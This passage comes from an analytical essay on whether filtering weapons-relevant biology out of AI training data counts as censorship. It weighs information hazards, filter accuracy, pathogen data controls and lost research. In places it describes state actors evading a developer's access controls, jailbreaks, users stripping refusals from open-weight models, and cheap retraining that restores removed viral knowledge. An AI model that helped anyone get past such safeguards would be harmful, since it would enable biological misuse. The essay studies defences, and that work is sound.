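Asheim's test suits novels better than weapons science, however. His censor wants to protect readers from the "fancied effects" of their own reading, and Asheim noted that no solid studies had shown books to harm anyone. Developers use hazard filters to protect other people from what a reader might do. Trusting the reader is a good answer to someone who fears that a novel will corrupt the young, but the danger in weapons science comes from a rational, capable reader with a bad purpose. An airport screener also looks only for reasons to stop a bag, and few people would call that a fault. The test is therefore more useful for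 identifying what is lost through a hazard filter than for deciding whether the loss is justified.

### Libraries, encyclopedias, search indexes and textbooks

Comparing a model to a library shows how much readers may depend on one supplier, especially in Asheim's small town. But a library, unlike a model, has a catalogue, so readers can see that a book is missing and try to get it elsewhere. A model also explains the material and helps apply it to a problem, while a library only lends the text. A gap in a model therefore hinders both an honest student and a dangerous reader more than a missing book would.

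Like a model, an encyclopedia condenses many sources into one general account, and few people would call it censored because it lacks laboratory protocols. Readers know roughly what an encyclopedia is for and can check whether it has an article on a subject. Omissions are harder to spot in a general-purpose model, which has no list of articles or obvious limits and may fill a gap with a plausible guess.

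The search index is the best comparison for power over texts that other people own. If a search company drops a page, the page stays online but few people find it. Messina notes that Google handles nearly 90% of searches and that many people can't imagine doing without it. He still thinks the remedies for a dominant company, such as competition law or the regulation of monopolies, should differ from those for a state. Unlike a model, a search engine leads the user to the original text, which they can check. Its operator can also restore a page without rebuilding the index, whereas a developer who wants to restore a model's knowledge of a subject has to train the model further.

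The best analogy for defenders of removal is a textbook. Its author decides what students should learn, and nobody objects when a chemistry textbook explains how nerve agents act on the body but deliberately omits how to make them. But a textbook names its author, other specialists can review it, and students who outgrow it move on to the research literature. Developers offer the same model to students and researchers, so an omission that suits students may hinder researchers.

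### What matters more than the label

A bad motive is enough to condemn a removal, for example if a developer used biosecurity as a pretext for dropping studies that embarrassed its investors, but a good motive does much less to excuse one, because censors often have good motives. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists who suppress research mainly want to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. In a 1948 survey of psychologists that they cite, 17% of the men and 25% of the women wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexuality censored, and some were worried about the young. Motives can also be mixed. Asheim described librarians who rejected books to avoid trouble and keep their jobs, and a developer might filter data both to prevent an epidemic and to avoid bad publicity.

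Whether the developer removes knowledge secretly matters most. Messina compares two imaginary social networks that remove posts for their politics. One openly describes itself as a space for conservatives, and he thinks it should be free to remove them. The other promises an open forum and removes the posts covertly, which deceives its users. A developer that removes knowledge secretly but never claimed its model was complete is less dishonest than the second network. But users can't make up for a gap they don't suspect, and outsiders can't check the developer's motive without knowing what it removed.

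Secrecy also lets people disguise their reasons for rejecting something. Clark and colleagues cite a study in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. Similarly, a developer that reports only "data cleaning" could be removing documents because they are poor in quality, dangerous or politically objectionable.

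Candea suggests that people accept silencing more readily from experts who also restrict themselves. Members of the French film classification board, for instance, must not discuss a director's intentions or make value judgements about a film. He adds that people may accept being silenced by their peers because the roles can be reversed. A virologist, however, will probably never run a developer's filter, so the developer has more need to bind itself to limits that outsiders can see.

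Market power and the availability of the knowledge elsewhere mostly affect how serious the harm is. If models differ in what they omit and the papers are easy to find, a gap in one model is a nuisance. If all the leading models lacked the same subject and people no longer looked elsewhere, the gap would be close to a ban in Asheim's small town. The present situation is closer to a nuisance, because only some developers confirm that they filter and the papers remain public. A narrow, openly declared filter can therefore be defensible even if it counts as censorship, while a secret filter covering whole fields would need a far stronger defence, even if its developer called it selection.

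## The case for removal

Defenders of removal can accept most of the case for open science and still want some science left out of AI models. They are concerned with a small part of science, where one successful misuse could kill millions. They argue that even a small chance of mass death can outweigh the research benefits, which are real but spread thinly over many projects.

### Information hazards

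The philosopher Bostrom (2011) coined the usual term for this concern, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards*. He defined it as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom distinguished several forms of the hazard. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea, such as building a bomb from nuclear fission, is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out especially potent information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so finding the most effective one takes a long search, and anyone who singles out the best candidates shortens it.

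Defenders of removal can use Bostrom's idea of attention hazards to answer the objection that the removed papers are public anyway. A dangerous paper in an archive is one among millions, but a model that has learned the paper's contents could pick them out, explain them and apply them to a user's problem. Bostrom wrote before such models existed, so this extends his argument.

The same idea counts against clumsy filtering. Bostrom warned that attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that published a full list of what it had removed might show misusers what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution, which also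 makes the filter harder for outsiders to check.

Bostrom argued that threats to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote, and he thought biotechnology might pose such a threat. Defenders of removal apply the same reasoning to disasters short of extinction. They multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, and the result can be large even when the probability is small.

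Bostrom catalogued information hazards, however, without concluding that anyone should remove information, and he expressly declined to weigh the hazards against the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers, and he noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He left open whether an unyielding commitment to free inquiry is the best policy overall. His account shows that true information can cause harm, but a defender of filtering still has to show that the harm in a particular case is great enough to justify removal.

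### Evidence about the threat

Making a biological weapon is hard. The law professor Doni Bloomfield said in Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* that some states and several well-funded terrorist groups have failed at it. He worries that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude may eventually help non-experts make infectious agents, and that specialised biological models could speed up the design of new ones. Researchers at Stanford have already used a biological model to design viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli* more effectively than natural ones, though the designed viruses don't infect people.

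In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as Bettelheim and Owens reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026). In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were running significant dual-use research programmes and routinely evading its access controls, but not that Claude was bringing a biological threat close.

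These cases support filtering less than they may seem to. Researchers who work for a state can read the virology literature without a model's help, so removing it from the model would probably hinder them less than it would hinder amateurs. Anthropic concluded that it needed better ways to verify who its users are.

Bettelheim and Owens also cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger in AI's help to less skilled actors and states, the group a filter is most likely to stop. But the survey does not quantify "meaningfully", and neither it nor Anthropic's cases give a probability of catastrophe.

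In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing whether or when they would happen. This is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't establish how much science a developer should give up for them.

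### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

Filtering is worth its drawbacks only if it works. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text and varied what the filter removed. They could therefore attribute differences between the models to filtering, which nobody can do by comparing two commercial models that differ in many other ways.

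The researchers also had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology part of WMDP, so a model can do well with little knowledge of biology. They made two stricter versions. The first has the 868 multiple-choice questions that remained after they dropped every question that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second is a completion test of 1,076 questions. Instead of showing the model all the options together, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

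| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives about 25% on both biology tests, so the well-known result that filtered models score near chance comes from the completion test. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

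(43.0 − 35.4) / (43.0 − 25) = 7.6 / 18.0 ≈ 42%

Some of the remaining advantage may come from shrewd guessing, which O'Brien and colleagues suspected when one of their attacks raised multiple-choice scores but not completion scores. Still, anyone who cites the study as proof of complete ignorance is relying on the more favourable of the two tests.

The general tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. The strong filter lowered the average score by about half a percentage point, and the weak filter raised it by nearly two points. Virology and neighboring fields make up only a small part of such tests, so the averages can't show how filtering affected performance in them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

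The models were also far smaller and less capable than leading commercial ones, and O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Biological sequence models provide some evidence on the effect of size. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the loss was greater in the larger models. Language models may not follow the same pattern.

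The case for filtering also applies only to knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with bad requests from all sorts of text, whereas a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch. If they are right, success in filtering out weapons science is not evidence that filtering would work against offensive opinions.

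### Why lasting ignorance matters for open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues then tested how much retraining on the removed subject it took to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had. Those safeguards act on a model that has already learned the subject, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

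Removal matters most when a developer releases an open-weight model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, add safeguards after an incident, or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also disable the refusals and monitoring that protect a hosted model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Safety then depends on what the parameters contain. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon appear in one that nobody supervises.

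Developers can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so they can't correct the mistake of removing too little dual-use material. If they remove too much, they can restore it in their next model, though in the meantime scientists lose some convenience and perhaps some discoveries. This difference favours caution in borderline cases, but only for subjects where the worst misuse would be catastrophic.

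O'Brien and colleagues point out that their models did not withstand very much retraining in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to begin such an attack could continue it at little extra cost. They think collecting good enough material would be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, but they did not measure this. An obstacle of that size would probably stop a lone amateur, but a state could easily overcome it.

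Newer methods may make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of a subject throughout pretraining, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The result is promising for safety, but it also means that a vaccine laboratory would find it harder to restore the missing subject for its own work. Choosing correctly what to remove therefore matters more when the removal is harder to reverse.

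Filtering adds less to the safety of closed models, whose developers have other safeguards. It could still help when a jailbreak gets past those safeguards, because the model would have less of the dangerous knowledge to reveal.

### What filtered models can do with supplied text

A filtered model lacks knowledge of a subject but can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were designed so that an expert could answer them from memory, and a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

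This weakens the safety claim, because someone who wants to misuse the model can give it the right papers, and a model with a search tool may find them itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person able to use the search tool could also search without the model, so the model probably adds little in such cases. This reply is only partly convincing, because a person who has the technical papers may still need help understanding them, and models are good at explaining.

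The result also weakens the censorship claim. A virologist can include the filtered-out papers in her prompt and ask the model to summarise or criticise them, so she mainly loses information she wouldn't have known to look for.

Answering an easy question from one abstract is much simpler than combining twenty papers or working out why an experiment failed. Human experts search the web for answers in their field more effectively than other people do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open problem whether the same holds for models on complex tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models. If models without the filtered knowledge use papers poorly, filtering protects the public more than the abstract test suggests, but it also hinders researchers more. If they use papers well, both effects are smaller. A defender who calls filtering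 safe because the knowledge is gone therefore can't dismiss the harm to research by saying that researchers can supply the papers, and a critic who calls filtering damaging for the same reason can't dismiss the protection by saying that malicious users can supply them.

Developers could close this gap by adding circuit breaking, which made the models fail on the removed subject even when given the abstract. But it would also stop the models from working with the virologist's papers, and developers would lose their best answer to the charge of censorship. Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text, as did every other defence they tried.

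O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models in that a filtered model can still use information it is given. A developer could filter dual-use science out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. This resembles the register that Mill preferred for poisons, except that users are checked before they get access.

### Restricting new pathogen data at its source

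A filter affects only the developer's own copy of the data. As long as the original data stays online, someone else can train a filtered biological model on what the developer left out. Researchers have done this with the DNA model Evo 2, and the further training improved its predictions about human viruses.

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Pannu and others proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a narrow band of pathogen data before it becomes public. The proposal covers only data that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can recall data already on the open web. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that regulating AI models would be difficult, since building them is becoming cheap and many people can do it. Producing new biological data still takes money and expertise, so that data is easier to control.

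A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five tiers for biological data. The vast majority of the data falls in the lowest tier.

| Tier | New data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
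| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses only |
| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural ones, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

For the top two tiers, scientists would work in trusted research environments, where they would run their programs on the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Medical researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patients' records. If a scientist trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the operator would stop her from exporting its parameters.

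An independent Pathogen Data Board, with members from biology, AI, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want decisions on a guaranteed timetable and appeals to a neutral body, because the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and some scientists find their decisions arbitrary. They also want officials to lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing then saves lives. The benefit would depend heavily on how fast officials acted, since sharing can matter most before anyone has recognised how serious the outbreak is.

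The proposal interferes with science more directly than hazard filtering does. A virologist can still read a paper that a developer has filtered out of its training data, but under this system she couldn't freely download new data in the upper tiers, whether or not she used AI. This clearly departs from Merton's norm of common ownership. In return, she would know about the restriction, see the rules and be able to appeal, none of which a developer's filter usually offers. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to guard against harmful use of AI, so at least some scientists accept the general idea.

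The restricted band may also be broader than it sounds. Tier 1 has light controls, but it covers the viruses of plants and fungi as well as those of people, the same broad boundary that Evo 2's makers drew. The higher tiers are based on the assumption that models become dangerous mainly by learning from data that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that proves generally possible, they would have to revise the tiers, and sequences are much more common in biology than the trait data. Most countries with major biological laboratories would also need to adopt the system, or the data would appear elsewhere.

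Controlling data at the source could benefit open science by reducing the need for controls later. If misusers can't get the data they would need to retrain a model, developers have less reason to hold back open-weight releases. Axios quotes Pannu complaining that developers now exclude viral data by their own best guess, without expert guidance on which data matter.

### A break-even calculation

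A simple calculation shows what defenders need to establish. Suppose that filtering costs society 1 billion dollars of research value a year, and that a catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars. Both figures are invented for illustration. Filtering breaks even when the yearly reduction in risk, multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe, equals the yearly cost in research:

1 billion / 10 trillion = 1 / 10,000

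Filtering must cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 10,000 each year to be worthwhile. Because this reduction is small, defenders think the stakes can justify filtering even when misuse is unlikely.

But some people who can't get help from a filtered model will get it elsewhere, from published papers, an unfiltered model or a skilled accomplice. Suppose nine in ten misusers could do so and would be just as likely to succeed. Only a tenth of the risk that the filter blocks would then actually disappear:

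required blocked risk × 1/10 = 1/10,000

required blocked risk = 1/1,000

The filter must now block misuse that would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If 99 in 100 misusers had an alternative, that chance would have to be 1 in 100, or about one catastrophe a century from users of the filtered models alone. The case for removal therefore depends as much on how easily misusers can find substitutes as on how terrible the outcome would be, though defenders of removal usually say more about the outcome.

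The calculation counts lost research only as lost money, but some of that research would protect people from epidemics. If filtering slowed vaccine work enough to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, it would have to reduce the risk by another 1 in 20,000 to compensate. The total reduction needed would then be 3 in 20,000, before allowing for substitutes.

Ten trillion dollars is a poor measure of millions of deaths, and no sum of money represents human extinction, so a defender of removal can reasonably use a higher figure. But if the figure can rise without limit, even a tiny probability will justify removing almost any subject, including most of microbiology. Defenders therefore need to show a credible way the removed documents would help someone cause the disaster.

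The calculation leaves out the censorship objection. Someone who objects to a company deciding in private what to remove from a model would still object if there were no research losses. A filter that saves more money than it costs could also set a precedent for less defensible removals, and that harm is hard to measure in dollars.

A developer should credit the filter only with reducing risk that its other safeguards would have missed. For a closed model with good refusals and monitoring, that reduction may be too small to justify a broad filter. Users of an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, so the filter provides most of whatever protection there is. The case for removal is therefore strongest for a narrow filter on a capable open-weight model, in a subject where the missing knowledge is hard to get elsewhere.

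## How much legitimate science filters remove

Critics and defenders of hazard filtering disagree about how much harmless science it removes. The public evidence comes from a few experiments, most of them on small models.

The answer also depends on what people measure. The easiest figure for developers to measure is the share of all documents that a filter removes. The share of those removals that are false positives, meaning harmless documents removed as hazardous, is a better measure of the filter's accuracy. But a scientist mainly cares how much of her own field is missing, and she can't learn that from either figure. If a field has 200,000 documents in a collection of 400 million, a filter could remove the whole field while removing only one in 2,000 documents overall.

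### What one filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the main pretraining text, or roughly 35 million of about 410 million documents. The strong filter removed 8.3 million of about 89 million late-stage documents, and the weak filter removed 4.4 million.

The researchers published twelve of the documents that the weak filter had removed, two chosen at random from each of six late-stage sources.

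| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | A review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease; a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | A report on immune cells in lung transplant rejection; a news story on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Wikipedia | An article on combination antibiotics; a page on a 2020 college basketball tournament |
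| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | A question about single-cell RNA sequencing; a question about protecting software from reverse engineering |
| Instruction-following examples | Sentences to translate into French, one of them on drought monitoring; a popular article on deadly viruses, with a summary |
| Science questions and answers | An answer on proteins and the progress of prostate cancer; an answer on improving amoxicillin against resistant bacteria |

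At least seven of the twelve are ordinary medical or biological science, and none explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The filter probably caught the basketball page because it mentions the pandemic, which ended the tournament after one day. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common source of false positives, and they thought most removals from Stack Exchange were mistakes.

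Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate. Choosing two from each source also gives the basketball page as much weight as a scientific paper, although papers and web pages made up the vast majority of removals. The researchers concluded that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates", but they did not measure them on the real text because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult.

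False-positive counts also understate how much legitimate science a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues treated documents about drugs and antimicrobial resistance as likely correct removals because these subjects are close to their filter's target. A doctor who treats resistant infections would still consider such documents legitimate science. Even a filter that made no mistakes would remove useful research if its makers defined the target broadly.

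Some of the excess came from a cautious setting. The weak filter dropped a document if the classifier's score for any part of it exceeded 0.0105, or about a 1% probability of being hazardous, so a long textbook could be removed because of a single page. O'Brien and colleagues also made a milder version that used the classifier throughout and raised the threshold to 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the main text and 2.02% of the late-stage text. They released a model trained on the result but left it out of their main tests, so the study doesn't show how much of the protection the milder filter keeps.

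### Why most removals can be harmless

A filter can classify nearly every document correctly and still remove mostly harmless ones, because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a collection has 400 million documents, of which 400,000 (0.1%) are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents removes 380,000 of them.

The other 399.6 million documents are harmless. If the filter has a false-positive rate of 5%, it also removes 19.98 million of them. The hazardous share of everything it removes is then:

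380,000 / (380,000 + 19,980,000) ≈ 2%

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter removes only 399,600 harmless documents:

380,000 / (380,000 + 399,600) ≈ 49%

Even a filter that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand removes slightly more harmless documents than hazardous ones, but it keeps over 19 million documents that the less accurate filter would have removed.

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning limits what share of a real filter's removals can have been hazardous. If 0.1% of a collection is hazardous and a filter removes 8.42% of the collection, at most 1.2% (0.1 / 8.42) of the removed documents can be hazardous. The table gives this upper limit for two of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their main text.

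| Hazardous share of the collection | Blocklist alone (removes 8.42%) | Classifier with threshold 0.5 (removes 0.94%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at most 1.2% | at most 11% |
| 0.5% | at most 5.9% | at most 53% |
| 1% | at most 12% | up to 100% |

The researchers did not estimate how much of the collection is actually hazardous, which depends on where people draw the line. For half of the blocklist's removals to be hazardous, at least 4.2% of the collection, or about 17 million documents, would have to be hazardous, which is hard to believe of general web text.

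The damage a filter does to science depends on how many of the harmless documents it removes are scientific and how many other documents contain the same facts. A high share of harmless removals does not by itself prove serious damage, because documents such as a news story about a cancelled basketball tournament don't matter to research.

### How a blocklist affects ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues did test their blocklist on labelled documents. In a test set made from WMDP's papers and rewritten versions of them, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, and 58% of everything it flagged was threat-related. The published totals for that set are 9,782 threat-related documents and 12,884 harmless ones, which is enough to work out how many harmless documents it flagged:

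threat-related documents flagged: 9,782 × 0.9802 ≈ 9,588

all documents flagged: 9,588 / 0.5828 ≈ 16,452

harmless documents flagged: 16,452 − 9,588 = 6,864

share of harmless documents flagged: 6,864 / 12,884 ≈ 53%

Most of these harmless documents were general biology papers, or such papers rewritten by a language model as articles, lectures or exams. A filter that relied on the blocklist alone, as the strong filter did, would therefore drop about half of this kind of text. The loss could be greater in fields close to virology, because WMDP's general biology collection excluded papers containing biosecurity keywords.

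The terms on the blocklist help explain the result. A published sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine", and the names of an HIV drug (elvitegravir), a standard liquid for growing cells and a standard enzyme for copying DNA. The researchers kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in threat-related ones, so up to 60% could be in general biology. A cancer study that used both the liquid and the enzyme would contain the two terms needed to flag it.

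This is good evidence against using a blocklist alone, but much weaker evidence against filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues see better classification as an engineering problem developers can solve, and their milder filter removed about a ninth as much of the main text.

### Anthropic's experiment and its later doubts

The filter that Chen and colleagues tested cut their model's advantage over guessing on weapons-related questions by about a third, without significantly lowering its scores on harmless tests. They compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents, so the filtered model's worse performance was not simply due to having less text.

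The tests of harmless knowledge included chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects at school and university level. When the researchers tried more aggressive filtering thresholds, scores fell most on these questions.

The researchers also checked some flagged documents by hand and found that these matched what the filter was meant to catch. They did not report how many documents the filter removed. On generated examples, their classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of hazardous documents it catches with the share of its removals that are correct. The share of correct removals would probably be lower on real web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

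The experiment supports the claim that a developer can remove some hazardous knowledge with little measured downside. But the filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so the experiment doesn't establish that a developer can remove most of that knowledge with as little downside.

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a less favourable account on X in early 2026, writing that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right approach. He reported that removing only information directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry. He was not sure the reduction in risk would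 outweigh the harm to useful life-science work, and he expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with search tools.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that he was glad of the account but that people needed more evidence before changing their minds. He asked how much harmless related knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether the company had used a simple blocklist or several filtering stages, tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks, and replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. His most basic question was whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

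Replacing the removed documents with other material can restore some of the lost science. O'Brien said that adding extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge in his project. The published scores are consistent with this. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. The weakly filtered model, whose training data included replacement documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared, scored 44.8%. But extra general biology can't replace a specialised fact that appears only in the removed papers.

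Wei's account is useful because Wei had access to a leading developer's work, but it contains no figures that outsiders can check. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid gaps in its models, and Wei was explaining why the company preferred another safeguard. O'Brien also has an interest in the method he helped develop.

The two accounts may be compatible. O'Brien's team tested whether small models could recall facts, while Anthropic needed confidence that much more capable models with search tools could not help someone make a weapon. A narrow filter could meet O'Brien's standard but not Anthropic's. If the stricter standard requires removing much of biology and chemistry, the loss to science is far greater than any published experiment on language models suggests.

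### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents also removes harmless text. A history of a city's hospitals might contain two paragraphs on treating an infection, and a document filter has to keep or drop the entire history. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens instead.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it was medical. The researchers then applied either loss masking or removal to the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still received the tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. Removal also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

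To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained models of 521 million parameters, with each filter removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both methods brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

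More precise classifiers can reduce how much legitimate science a filter removes, but some is still lost. The best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels were imperfect. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filters worsened performance across the board. They call filtering "a blunt instrument" because a classifier finds text related to a subject, whether or not that text gives a model a dangerous ability.

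Medicine is also easier to filter out than weapons science in one respect. Much of biology lies outside medicine, so a filter can remove medicine and still leave that biology in, but a vaccine developer and someone trying to make a virus more transmissible may need the same paper. More precise filtering can't separate the two uses when the same sentence serves both.

### Viruses in biological sequence models

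Researchers can measure losses more directly in models of proteins and DNA, where they can identify exactly which sequences they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins but had little effect on predictions about other proteins. Their detailed results show which virologists would lose most.

One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. Scores on the 186 sets for non-viral proteins barely changed.

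The loss was mainly in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the model's average score dropped by 0.342 across six sets of measurements. For the influenza family, it dropped by only 0.018 across nine sets. A filter meant to reduce the danger from pandemic viruses would therefore have made the model much less useful for HIV research while barely affecting work on influenza. The drops did not match how dangerous the viruses are, probably because the unfiltered model was best at retroviruses and its scores there had further to fall.

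A narrower filter achieved over 60% of a broad filter's intended effect while removing far less data. In models of 650 million parameters, the researchers compared removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the collection) with removing only those of viruses that infect humans (0.11%). The broad filter removed about 42 times as many entries but raised the models' average prediction error on viral proteins, the intended effect, only about 1.6 times as much. The narrow filter left the viruses of plants, insects and bacteria in the data, and its effect was mostly limited to the viral families it excluded.

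Filtering hurt larger models more because their unfiltered counterparts gained more from viral data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers trained each model only once and studied a single model family that is relatively weak on viruses, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

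Users can reverse the loss by training the model further on the missing proteins, which restored the largest model's performance for less than 80 dollars of computing time. A virology laboratory with the data and skill could do this, and so could someone who intends harm. For models of this size, filtering therefore harms expert virologists less, and protects less against expert misuse, than it appears to from the initial scores. Biologists who lack the skill to retrain a model still lose the predictions.

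The evidence on the DNA model Evo 2 is less informative. *ViroBench* (2026) tested how closely models could reproduce the protein-coding parts of viral sequences. On short sequences, the largest version of Evo 2 scored 27.3, compared with 26.8 for the older Evo 1.5. These scores don't show the effect of leaving viruses out, because nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained with them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) instead compares Evo 2 before and after further training on the viruses it lacked. That shows what users can add later, but a model trained on the viruses from the start might perform differently. Maiwald and colleagues likewise conclude that Evo 2's performance without the exclusion is unknown.

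### Chemistry and computer security

None of these experiments measured losses in chemistry or computer security separately. Chen and colleagues combined chemistry and biology in one score, so good results in biology could hide a loss in chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues targeted only biological threats and used documents on offensive computer security as examples of harmless text for their classifier. Their filter still removed the Stack Exchange question about protecting software, which shows that a filter can mistakenly remove text from fields far from its target.

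The results for biology may not apply to computer security. A report of a software flaw often explains both the attack and the repair, and defenders need both. This could make accurate filtering harder, but only an experiment could show how much knowledge defenders would lose.

### What college-level tests miss

The main evidence that filtering removes little legitimate science is that filtered models score well on tests of harmless subjects. These tests are poor at detecting losses that a specialist would notice.

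Tests of how much legitimate science filters remove often leave out the fields most at risk. To check that their models kept harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They deliberately excluded its virology and medical genetics questions, which overlap with the knowledge they were trying to remove. This makes sense for testing whether the filter spares more distant subjects, but the test can't detect a loss of virology knowledge.

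The hazard test, WMDP, counts some useful knowledge as dangerous. One of its questions is about which viral vector (a virus altered to carry genes) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists need to know this. If a filtered model gets the question wrong, its developers record an improvement in safety, and no other score measures the loss to medicine.

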